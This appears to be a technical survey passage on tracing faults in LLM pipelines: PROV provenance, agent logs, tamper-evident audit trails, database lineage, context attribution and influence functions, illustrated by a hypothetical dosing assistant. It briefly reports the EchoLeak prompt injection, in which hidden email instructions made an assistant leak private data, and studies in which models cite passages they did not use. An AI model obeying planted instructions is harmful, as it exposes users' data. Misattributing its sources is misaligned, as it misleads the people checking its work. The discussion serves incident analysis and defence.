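A trace centres on operations, whereas the PROV data model, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013, gives equal weight to the data that pass between them. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

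In the dosing assistant, the weight row is an entity, and the join is an activity that used the row and generated a new one. The template used the new row and generated the prompt, and the model call used the prompt and generated the answer. The hospital can follow these links back from the 231 mg order to the weight row, then forward from that row to every other dose that depends on it, so it knows which other orders to check.

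The links record what an activity used, but an activity can use something that doesn't affect the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a model call uses the whole prompt, perhaps including the patient's age, and the log can't show which parts led to 231. For database queries, algebraic rules can trace an output to the inputs behind it, but nobody has such rules for a model call.

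*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, each tool run and model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. Another record holds the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature. Developers capture this by adding a short marker to each tool's code and wrapping the model.

Souza and colleagues tried the system on an imitation of a metal 3D-printing workflow that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing. A physics model predicts how several control options would affect the next layer, another program scores them, and GPT-4o picks one. Each decision informs the next, so one bad choice can affect many layers. A researcher who finds a surprising decision can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace it back to the sensor data, or trace it forward to the layers it influenced.

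The evaluation consists of example queries and does not measure whether they help people find faults faster or more accurately. A query returns the path that a value took, but somebody still has to judge where on that path it went wrong. This first implementation also records only an agent's identifier and name, although the data model allows more, such as model and tool versions. Without versions, a graph would not show when a change to a model or tool took effect.

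*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing AI agents and distinguishes links by their origin. The harness can log some links directly, such as which prompt a call used. A person or a model infers others afterwards. The weakest links are an agent's own statements, such as citations, because a model may cite a passage it did not use. A log can record that an agent sent a message, but not whether the message changed the outcome. Finding that out takes a further test, such as rerunning the request without the message.

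### How much a fuller log helps

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fuller log improves attribution, using a benchmark they built called TraceElephant. They ran three AI agent systems on public test tasks in web research and software repair and collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed. A proxy between each system and its language model recorded every request and response, so the traces show what each component received as well as what it produced. The traces also contain metadata such as the task, each component's prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

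Three people experienced in debugging such systems identified the responsible component and the decisive step in each failure. Chen and colleagues define that step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. If a join lost the unit and a unit check then let the value in pounds through, this rule would attribute the failure to the check, although a hospital should repair both.

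Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some disagreement about the step is therefore normal even with complete traces, though the annotators later agreed on every label.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o by default, look for the component and the step, and withheld parts of the trace. These are the results when the model could browse the trace and choose what to read:

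| The log contains | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The model found the right step in about 67 of the 220 failures with full traces, but in only about 37 with outputs alone. Removing the inputs reduced its accuracy more than removing the metadata. The drop does not depend on the model browsing the trace, since a version that read the whole trace at once also fell, from 0.28 to 0.16.

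Chen and colleagues separately examined 184 failures from Who&When, an earlier benchmark whose logs contain only outputs. They judged that at least 21% of these failures were impossible for developers to attribute reliably.

Replay added much less. The model proposed up to three suspect steps, and the system then reran the task, changed the input at a suspect step to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and observed the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. That is about seven more failures traced to the correct step, which could be chance in a sample this size.

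The test was easier than diagnosing many real failures because the model received the correct answer to each task or the results of the software tests. Without them, step accuracy with full traces was 26.1%, and a hospital seldom has a reference answer for each dose. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so a newer one would probably find more of the steps, but it still couldn't read inputs missing from the log.

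TraceElephant labels failures by component and step rather than as data, integration or model faults, so it is only indirect evidence for the dosing case. Chen and colleagues' explanation still applies to that case, though. Recorded inputs let an investigator distinguish a component that received bad information from one that reasoned badly about good information.

### Information outside the trace

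A trace of one request does not show what the developer changed the week before. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan describe three categories of information that investigators need:

- Activity logs hold every input and output of the model and of each part of the harness, along with the model's written reasoning, times and identifiers.
- System documentation and access cover training methods, a change log for each version, and runtime settings. For serious incidents, investigators may also need to run the same version of the model.
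- Tool information covers each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

The dosing assistant uses the ordering system as a tool, and that system's state includes any order already open for the patient. If the system adds a new order without cancelling the old one, the patient can get too high a dose even though the model and the parser were both right.

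Ezell and colleagues link each kind of record to possible causes and sort those causes into three groups. System factors come from development and design, contextual factors from the task, tools and information, and cognitive errors from how the agent handles its inputs. These groups do not match the division into model, data and integration faults. For example, system factors include both training data and the harness, so they can include both a model fault and an integration fault. The records can still be used to separate the two, because training documentation is relevant to the model fault and harness logs are relevant to the integration fault.

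They propose that incident reports contain redacted logs along with exact versions and settings, while developers keep complete logs for investigators who ask. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows why these records are needed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. It is unclear from public information whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A log of the model's reasoning might help to settle this, although, as the paper notes, written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

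### Storage and sampling

Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day with one model call each. If the source rows, prompt, output and settings take 20 KB per request, the log grows by 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year, which is cheap to store. Logs for agents need far more space. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured an average of 4.6 MB per request and a maximum of 27.46 MB. At that average, 10,000 requests a day would fill about 17 TB a year. Recording added only 0.1% to the time each request took in that study.

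Part of a log's volume may be repetition, because an agent often resends the whole conversation with every call. If each of 20 calls adds 5 KB, the prompts total 1,050 KB but contain only 100 KB of distinct text. A log can store each piece once and refer to it afterwards. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) ran the same scripted task in seven agent frameworks. The agents read 182.7 KB of material in each framework, but the amount stored ranged from 188 KB to 1,254 KB.

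Operators can also save space by keeping only a sample of traces. If the hospital keeps a random 1%, any particular wrong dose has a 1% chance of being in the log. Even if ten patients get wrong doses, the chance that the log contains at least one of those doses is only about 10%. Keeping every trace with an error message does not help, because an order for 231 mg produces no error message.

*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes dropping individual spans instead of whole traces. Its tool, Autoscope, analyses the program's code so that the remaining spans preserve the structure of the trace. But a sampler might well discard the span for the join that dropped the unit, because that join ran without any sign of trouble.

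For a pipeline like the hospital's, it is safer to keep every full record at first and thin out the log after complaints have had time to arrive. That can take a while. Anthropic, for example, began investigating Claude Code in early March and made the last repair on 20 April. The law may also set a minimum retention period. Some successful requests should stay in the log for comparison with the failures.

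### Privacy and tampering

The fields needed to tell the faults apart are often sensitive. If the hospital redacts body weights because they are health data, it also removes the evidence. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* includes an option to log a hash of the prompt, a short code that is always the same for the same text. Nobody can compute the text directly from the hash, but an investigator or an intruder who knows the rest of the prompt can try every weight from 1 to 300 kg and see which one produces the stored hash. Storing the sensitive fields separately under strict access controls protects patients better than hashing and keeps the evidence.

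The company that runs a pipeline usually holds the logs, and it may have reasons to alter them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a hash chain to make changes visible. Each entry's hash is computed from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match, and a checking program reports the first mismatch.

Someone with full control of the log could still recompute the whole hash chain. As *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out, only a copy of a hash outside that person's reach would reveal this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on systems that periodically record such hashes on a blockchain.

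Users' rights to change or delete their data complicate the chain. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a digest (a hash of the content) instead of the stored content, so an operator can erase the content and still verify the chain. Users of chat services also edit earlier messages and regenerate answers. *VCT* (2026) treats these changes as legitimate branches of a conversation, but a simple chain cannot represent branches.

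Such protection seems to be rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no mention of it in the descriptions of the tracing and provenance systems they compared. This protection also cannot show that an entry was accurate or complete when the pipeline wrote it. If the logging code drops the unit column, the hash chain will protect a row without that column.

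## Database provenance and where it stops at the model call

Since the late 1990s, database researchers have developed methods for tracing a query result back to the rows it came from. These methods are exact for the parts of a pipeline that look up, merge and filter data, which in the dosing assistant are the steps between the weight feed and the prompt.

### Four kinds of provenance

Suppose the hospital adds a second weight feed as a backup. Call the patient's row in one feed w1 and in the other w2. Both feeds should deliver kilograms, but both copied the same clinic entry in pounds, so they deliver 154 for a patient who weighs 70 kg. The pipeline merges the feeds, drops the duplicate, and joins the weight with the dosing rule r, 1.5 mg per kg. The template then writes the resulting single row, which pairs 154 with 1.5 mg per kg, into the prompt.

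Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, define several ways to record where such a row came from:

| Kind | What it records | For the joined row |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | All input rows that contributed | {w1, w2, r} |
| Why-provenance | Each set of rows that suffices to produce the result | {w1, r} and {w2, r} |
| How-provenance | A formula for how the query combined the rows | w1·r + w2·r |
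| Where-provenance | The cells from which the query copied a value | For "154": the weight cells of w1 and w2 |

Lineage is the simplest of these, but it doesn't show that either feed alone would have produced the row. Why-provenance does, because it lists each sufficient set of inputs separately.

Where-provenance helps most in the integration route, where the feeds correctly deliver "154, lb" and the join loses the unit. The 154 in the prompt traces back to the two weight cells, but nothing in the prompt traces back to a unit cell. The "kg" has no source cell because it is fixed text in the template. An investigator can conclude that the pipeline passed on the number without its unit and that no step converted it, since a converted weight would be computed rather than copied.

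A step could still have read the unit column for another purpose, such as skipping rows with no unit, because where-provenance tracks only copying. To rule that out, the investigator needs the query itself or a record of the columns each step used.

Provenance also depends on how a programmer wrote the query. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same list of travel agencies. One copies each agency's name from a table of agencies and the other from a table of tours, so their where-provenance differs.

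### Multiplying and adding rows

The formula in the table comes from Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*. Their method gives each input row a symbol. If a query uses rows together, as a join does, it multiplies their symbols. If the same result can arise in alternative ways, as when two tables merge, it adds them. For the dosing row, the calculation has two steps:

- Merging the feeds gives the weight row the formula w1 + w2.
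- Joining that row with the rule gives (w1 + w2)·r = w1·r + w2·r.

A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, although subtraction and division need not exist. Green and colleagues proved that once a query has run with symbols, replacing those symbols with values from a semiring gives the same answer as running the query on the values themselves. If every row that is present is assigned 1, the formula gives 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, the number of ways to derive the dosing row. Using true and false instead of numbers shows whether the dosing row would exist.

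This makes it possible to test a repair on paper. If the hospital corrects only the first feed, the old w1 becomes 0 but w2·r remains, so the prompt would still contain 154. If the hospital had instead used a weight only when both feeds agreed, the formula would be w1·w2·r, and correcting either feed would have removed the wrong row. Both designs have the same lineage, {w1, w2, r}, so the hospital could not tell from lineage alone that one of them needs two repairs.

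### Cause and responsibility

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, turned such what-if questions into a definition of cause:

- A row is a counterfactual cause of a result if removing the row removes the result.
- A row is an actual cause if it becomes a counterfactual cause once certain other rows are gone. Those other rows form a contingency set, written Γ.
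- A row's responsibility is 1/(1+|Γ|), where |Γ| is the size of its smallest contingency set. A row that is not a cause scores 0.

For the dosing row, the scores are:

| Row | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility | Is the row correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Empty | 1/(1+0) = 1 | Yes |
| w1 | {w2} | 1/(1+1) = 1/2 | No |
| w2 | {w1} | 1/(1+1) = 1/2 | No |

Responsibility measures how much the result depends on each row. The rule is the only correct row, but it has the highest score because the result cannot exist without it, whereas each feed has a substitute.

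Other scores have the same problem. *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) studies when different scores rank rows in the same order, including two from game theory, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index. By the paper's formulas, both rank the rule, r, above each feed. A row's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival makes the result appear when rows are added in random order, which is 2/3 for r and 1/6 for each feed. Its Banzhaf index is the share of combinations of the other rows in which adding it makes the result appear, which is 3/4 for r and 1/4 for each feed.

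Meliou and colleagues let an investigator exclude trusted rows from the analysis. If the hospital excludes the rule, only the two feeds remain as candidates. But this is safe only after the hospital has checked the rule, which it cannot do with the scores.

High responsibility scores can still lead a person to a fault. In an example from Meliou and colleagues, a user searches a film database for the genres of films directed by Tim Burton. Burton is known for dark fantasy, so the user is surprised to find "Musical" among the results. The lineage of that answer contains ten rows. The four with the highest responsibility, at 1/3 each, are the musical *Sweeney Todd* and three directors called David, Humphrey and Tim Burton. These rows let the user see that the query matched on last name only, so the fault was in the query even though every row in the database was true.

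Cloudflare's outage began with a similar mistake, a query that specified a table but not a database. An engineer could have traced the lineage of a duplicate row in the feature file to the second database, but would still have had to know that the row should not be there.

### Why an investigator still needs an oracle

Provenance shows what an output depended on. To find out what was wrong, an investigator also needs an oracle, which is any way to decide whether an output or a stored value is correct. Glavic (2021), in *Data Provenance*, illustrates this with a query that lists people who drink more than one cup of coffee a day. With provenance, a user who knows that one person on the list doesn't drink coffee has to check only one of the six input rows. In a table with millions of rows, this would eliminate far more checking. But provenance doesn't supply the knowledge the user needs to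 recognize the wrong output or to check the row.

In the dosing case, lineage narrows the search to three rows. Someone then has to check the rule against the guideline and weigh the patient again. Those checks can also go wrong, for instance if the nurse uses a scale set to pounds. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors (Extended Version)* (2026) treats data checks by people and programs as uncertain, and studies how mistakes in those checks carry over into query results.

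### Recording provenance during the query or afterwards

A system can record provenance while a query runs (eager capture) or compute it when somebody asks for it (lazy capture). *TrajectoryDB* (2026) contrasts one system of each kind. Smoke builds recording into the database's own operations to keep overhead low. GProM rewrites the query to compute provenance on demand, which adds no overhead until an investigator needs the provenance, but the investigator then has to wait.

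*Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024) presents PredTrace, a lazy method that starts with a condition describing the suspicious output row and works backwards through the pipeline to find the matching condition on each source table. For the dosing row, the condition "this patient, weight 154" would become a search of both feeds. PredTrace takes seconds and is up to ten times faster than earlier lazy methods. For some pipelines it can return only a superset of the lineage, which gives the investigator more rows to check.

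Lazy capture works only if the source rows have not changed, so it fails if a nurse has since corrected the weight. The hospital therefore needs either eager capture or a database that keeps old versions of its rows.

### What capture costs in data-preparation pipelines

Many AI pipelines prepare their data in Python instead of a database. There the steps include operations that database theory does not cover, such as filling in missing values. Several recent tools record provenance for these steps, in different detail:

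| Tool | Detail | Added time | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and colleagues | Every cell | 1.4 to 28 seconds | 20 MB to 1.04 GB |
| Belhajjame and colleagues | Every row, plus the columns involved in each step | Under 2 seconds | 0.36 to 10.44 MB |
| Zhao and Krishnan | Every cell of a numerical array | Up to 5 times slower cell by cell, up to 44 times slower for totals | At least 12 bytes per link |

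*Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that compares each table before and after a step and infers from the changes what the step did. The tool stores the provenance links in the W3C's PROV format. The paper tests it on three pipelines that prepare data for predicting credit risk, reoffending and income. The income pipeline used the most resources because one step turned seven columns of categories into yes/no columns. This added 90 columns to 32,561 records, or about 2.9 million new cells, and each cell needed its own link.

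*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) describes a tool that avoids most of that overhead by linking whole rows and adding a short string of bits to each step that changes the columns. If a feed has the columns patient, weight and unit, a step that keeps only the first two gets the bits 110. An investigator can combine the row links with these bits to trace single cells.

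They ran both tools on the same three pipelines, and the cell-level tool used between 187 MB and 4.0 GB of memory, several times the record sizes Chapman and colleagues had reported. The row-level records are 20 to 100 times smaller than even those reported sizes.

*Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2025) attaches to each number a list of the cells it came from. Totals add the most overhead because a sum over a million cells needs a million links. Even so, the overhead for totals over about 100 million cells was less than 50 seconds.

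This overhead matters for large batches, but a single dose depends on a handful of rows, so the hospital could record any of these levels of detail. For the integration route, the bits 110 would identify the step that dropped the unit. Nothing in the record would mark the drop as a mistake, though, because pipelines drop columns routinely, and usually for good reason.

All these tools lose detail when a step's inner workings are hidden. For a custom function, Chapman and colleagues' tool has to treat every input as used. Zhao and Krishnan likewise note that the simplest assumption for a black box is that every input contributed to every output.

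Database provenance can cover a model's training if the model is simple enough. *ProvQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) writes the training of five simple kinds of model, such as logistic regression, as database queries, and records how much each training row contributed to each change in the model's weights. This works because the query, unlike a call to a large language model, spells out every calculation.

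### The whole prompt as lineage

A language model computes the probabilities for each new token from all the tokens before it. The lineage of "231" is therefore the entire prompt, including the patient's name and any retrieved document, however irrelevant. The formula becomes one long product because the model uses all these inputs together. If an investigator takes that formula literally, every part of the prompt is a counterfactual cause with a responsibility of 1, so the ranking is useless.

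Treating the model's output as dependent on every part of the prompt surely overstates the dependence, since removing the patient's name would rarely change the dose. Other methods estimate which parts of a prompt mattered, either by examining the model's internal workings or by changing the prompt and comparing the outputs. Database provenance remains exact on both sides of the model call, from the source rows to the prompt and from the raw output to the order.

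In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) accept that nobody can track provenance through a black-box model. Their tool, BLIP, instead looks for a small part of the text from which the same model gives an equivalent answer, and stops when removing any further sentence would change the answer. A journalist checking a name taken from a 35-page police file can then read a few sentences instead of the whole file.

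The method suits correct answers. Lin and colleagues point out that if the answer is wrong, no provenance can be correct, because no part of the text would lead a person to the same answer. Someone investigating a failure usually starts with a wrong answer. In the model route, where the prompt correctly gives 70 kg, BLIP would probably return the lines with the weight and the rule, both of which are true. A pharmacist who reads them gets 105 mg. With the pharmacist's arithmetic as the oracle, the difference from 231 mg suggests that the model is at fault.

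### Added documents that remove an answer

The basic theory of provenance covers monotone queries, in which adding rows can add results but never remove any. Joins, unions and simple filters are monotone. As Azúa and Bertossi note, someone investigating a monotone query needs to consider only what would happen if rows were missing.

A model call breaks this rule because adding a document can remove an answer. Suppose the prompt gives the weight as 154 kg and the model returns 231 mg. If the harness also retrieves a note that the clinic records weights in pounds, a good model will convert the weight and return 105 mg instead. So one reason for the 231 mg answer is that the note was missing. Lineage can't show this because it lists only the inputs that were present.

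Lin and colleagues measured how often models behave monotonically. For each question, they took a minimal passage that reproduced the answer, added other sentences from the same text in 100 random combinations, and asked again. The answer stayed the same in about 90% of cases on average, ranging from 81% to 98% across three models and three question sets. More than 95% of the tasks met a weaker condition, that at least one way of adding sentences one at a time preserves the answer at every step.

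These figures probably make the hospital's position look better than it is. All the added sentences came from a text that had already produced the answer when used whole, so the test did not include new documents that contradict that answer. Someone investigating a wrong dose is often looking for such a document.

Database researchers are still extending provenance theory beyond monotone queries. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026), for example, uses semirings with a form of subtraction to handle queries that filter on a total or a count. Such extensions rely on the query to define exactly when one row cancels another, and a prompt contains no such definition.

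Models also break simpler rules of logic. *SemReuse* (2026) reports a test in which a language model judged whether rows of data met 46 different conditions. People had identified 24 pairs in which one condition implies the other, as "is an infant" implies "is a child". The implication held exactly in only one pair, where the second condition repeated the first word for word. In the median pair, the model rejected 9.3% of the rows under the second condition that it had accepted under the first. A database can replace one query with an equivalent one because such rules always hold, but an investigator can't rely on them when a model does the filtering.

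### The same prompt with different answers

The definition of a counterfactual cause assumes that a query gives one result with a row and one result without it. A language model may give several answers to the same prompt. If it answers 231 mg in 30% of runs when the prompt includes a sentence and in 20% without it, the definition does not settle whether the sentence caused a particular answer of 231 mg. Deleting the sentence and rerunning the model can mislead, because the answer might have changed anyway.

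A common remedy is to set the model's temperature to 0 so that it always picks the most probable token, which in theory makes the output repeatable. Lin and colleagues ran 500 questions from each of three sets 50 times at this setting. Between 1% and 7% of outputs differed in wording from the most common answer, partly because of rounding in the hardware. When another model compared the answers by meaning, the share that differed was mostly 1% or less and never above 3%.

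Lin and colleagues consider this variation insignificant, which is fair for a tool that helps people check answers. It matters more for a hospital with 10,000 requests a day, where 1% would be 100 answers. Many operators also choose a higher temperature, which makes answers vary more.

### Why probabilistic databases don't solve the problem

Probabilistic databases handle uncertainty by assigning each row a probability of being present and computing the probability of each query result. *ProvSQL* (2025) adds this to PostgreSQL by recording provenance and computing probabilities from it.

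Suppose each weight feed has a 10% chance of delivering 154 for this patient and the rule is certain. The formula w1·r + w2·r shows which events to combine. If the feeds were independent, the chance that at least one puts 154 into the prompt would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. But both feeds copied the same clinic entry, so they are right or wrong together, and the true chance is 10%. The common "tuple-independent" kind of probabilistic database assumes that rows are independent, which nearly doubles the estimate here.

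The model call is harder to fit in because a probabilistic database treats the rows as uncertain and the query as fixed, whereas in a model call the prompt is known and the calculation varies. A hospital could try to handle this by adding a row, m, for the event that the model calculates correctly. The formula for a right answer from a correct weight w would then be w·r·m. To use it, the hospital would need to know the probability of m and whether m is independent of everything else.

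The model's token probabilities do not give the probability that its answer is correct, because an answer the model rates as probable can still be wrong. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a meaning with a separate reference probability derived from stated evidence and assumptions.

An error rate from testing is not enough either, because it averages over many prompts. In Nusrat's test, one model scored 93.7% overall but nearly always got one type of calculation wrong, so its overall score would be a very poor estimate of the probability of m for that type.

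The independence of errors is just as doubtful. Suppose the hospital asks the same model to check each dose, and the model errs once in 1,000 requests in either role. Both calls would fail once in a million requests if their errors were independent, but could fail together almost once in 1,000 if the same misreading of the prompt causes both errors.

*OrLog* (2026) combines a model's judgments in this way. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that a search result meets each part of a query, and multiplies the probabilities when the result has to meet all of them. If the model estimates a 90% chance that a patient is an infant and a 90% chance that the patient is a child, the product is 81%. The right figure is 90%, because every infant is a child. OrLog uses its figures to rank search results, so such errors matter only if they change the order, but an investigator estimating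 the probability that the model caused a wrong dose needs an accurate figure.

A more general probabilistic database can represent dependent events by assigning a probability to every combination of them. Someone would first have to measure those probabilities by running the model many times on each kind of prompt.

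## Tracing an answer back to its context and its training data

Provenance tracking can identify exactly which records produced the result of a database query, but for a model call it can identify only the prompt as a whole. To find out which passages in the prompt affected the answer, researchers remove passages and measure how the answer's probability changes. The same approach would work for training data, but removing a training record means retraining the model, so most methods estimate the effect instead.

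### Removing parts of the prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that many later studies use for comparison. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, such as passages or sentences.
2. Remove a random subset of them.
3. Calculate the probability that the model now assigns to its original answer. The model does not have to write a new one.
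4. Repeat this with other random subsets, 32 to 256 times in their tests.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds from the sources present. Each source's weight in this model is its score.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights, so sources with little effect get a weight of zero. This sparseness keeps the number of repetitions low, and in one example 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

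Suppose the dosing assistant retrieves three passages: an intake note that gives the patient's weight as 154 kg, the dosing rule of 1.5 mg per kg, and storage instructions for the drug. The model answers 231 mg. The table shows invented probabilities for that answer, which are the same with or without the storage instructions:

| Passages present | Probability of "231 mg" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
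| Note and rule | 95.3% | 3 |
| Rule only | 1.8% | −4 |
| Note only | 11.9% | −2 |
| Neither | 0.012% | −9 |

Removing the note lowers the log-odds by 7 whether or not the rule is present, and removing the rule lowers them by 5 whether or not the note is present. The weights are therefore 7 for the note, 5 for the rule and 0 for the storage instructions, although LASSO would shrink the first two slightly. The effects would not be constant if measured in probabilities, because removing the note lowers the probability by 93.5 percentage points when the rule is present but only about 12 when it is absent.

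### A wrong document used or a right one ignored

The weights show what the answer depended on. The investigator still has to check whether the passages are true, and the two findings together suggest an explanation:

| The intake note gives | Its weight for "231 mg" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 154 kg (wrong) | High | The model faithfully used a wrong document |
| 70 kg (right) | Near zero | The model ignored the note |
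| 70 kg (right) | High | The model used the note but misread it or miscalculated |
| 70 kg (right) | Negative | The note made the wrong answer less likely, but something else outweighed it |

If the model used a wrong document, the fault is upstream, and the source row shows whether it is a data or an integration fault. The other explanations point to a model fault, unless another part of the prompt, such as a stray instruction to convert to pounds, also has a high weight.

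A citation checker would miss the third case because it looks for passages that support an answer, and no passage supports 231 mg for a patient of 70 kg. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this type of check corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which looks for the passages that led to the answer. Contributive attribution can also expose instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In the researchers' tests, ContextCite ranked the planted text first 85% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model and the type of attack.

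### Passages that duplicate each other

A linear fit assumes that each passage has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt. Suppose the harness retrieves two notes that both give 154 kg, much like the two weight feeds that copied the same clinic entry. The log-odds of "231 mg" are 3 with either note or both, and −4 with neither. The best linear fit gives each note a weight of 3.5, so it wrongly predicts that removing just one would lower the log-odds. Leave-one-out attribution, which removes one source at a time, gives both notes a score of zero, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model ignored them.

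Some methods score combinations of passages as well as single passages. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier tool of this kind could handle at most about 20 inputs, while SPEX, the predecessor of ProxySPEX, can handle about 1,000.

### Answers from the model's memory

A model may also take a fact from its training even when the prompt contains it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by replacing a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original value has relied on memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. The models' citations did not reliably identify these answers, since the four largest models attached a citation to between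 89% and 100% of their answers from memory.

They then checked whether attribution methods could pick out those answers without the substitution. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. On the one model where they ran ContextCite, it scored 0.507, and leave-one-out scored 0.541. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

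This is a hard test for ContextCite because the passages and the model's memory agreed on the value. When the two agree, deleting a passage changes little, whichever source the model used. The result for ContextCite also rests on only 35 answers from memory, but it shows that a low weight is poor evidence that a model ignored a document.

Substitution is a better check for the dosing assistant. If an investigator changes 154 kg to 160 kg in the prompt and the answer becomes 240 mg, the model used the weight. If the investigator instead keeps the weight at 154 kg and changes the rule from 1.5 to 1.6 mg per kg, the answer should become 246.4 mg. If it stays at 231 mg, the model probably used the usual dose from its training.

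Three details matter in such a test:

- The investigator has to change every copy of the value. Abbas and colleagues at first overlooked the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.
- The new value should be plausible. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.
- The model may notice the change. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false value but also gave the true one and objected to the source. Current models are far more capable and probably do this more often.

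### What context attribution costs

*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces answers through conversations with AI agents, reports that ContextCite needs 64 passes through the model for each attribution. Methods based on attention, the model's internal weighting of earlier tokens, need one. For a hospital with 10,000 requests a day, running ContextCite on every answer would add 640,000 passes a day, so it makes more sense to run it only on answers that someone has questioned.

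Several studies try to reduce this computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that a linear fit is specific to one example, so each new answer needs its own removals, and proposes a method that learns to use attention instead. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out attribution, in part by running the removals on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less its results match those of the original. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out effect with a proven guarantee, provided the model meets a stability condition.

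A hospital that rents its model also depends on what the provider returns. The method in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) works with commercial services that return token probabilities. If the service returns only text, an investigator can use the method that Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, which trains a separate model on observed prompts and responses and uses it to score the sentences. Scoring this way needs no further calls to the original model, but the investigator has to trust that the separate model depends on the same sentences as the original.

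### Influence functions

If the prompt was right and the model is at fault, the developer may want to know which training records caused the mistake. In the earlier example, these were old charts from clinics that had mixed up their units. The hospital usually can't find such records itself, because that requires access to the training data and the model's parameters.

Retraining without a record would show that record's effect, but nobody can do this for millions of records. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. The idea comes from robust statistics, and researchers adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as follows:

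influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training record, q is the output under investigation, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The calculation runs from right to left:

- ∇L(z), the gradient, lists how the loss on the record would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly.
- H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the average training loss, or how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the record's gradient into an estimate of how the parameters would shift without the record.
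- ∇L(q)ᵀ turns that shift into a change in the loss on the output.

With n training records, removing one changes the loss on q by about 1/n times that record's score. A positive score means removing the record would make the output less likely, so the record supported the output.

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Suppose the model learns θ, the dose per kilogram, by averaging ten charts. Nine charts show 1.5 mg/kg, and one shows 3.3 mg/kg because somebody gave a 70 kg patient 231 mg. The model learns θ = 1.68 mg/kg and outputs a dose of 117.6 mg for a 70 kg patient.

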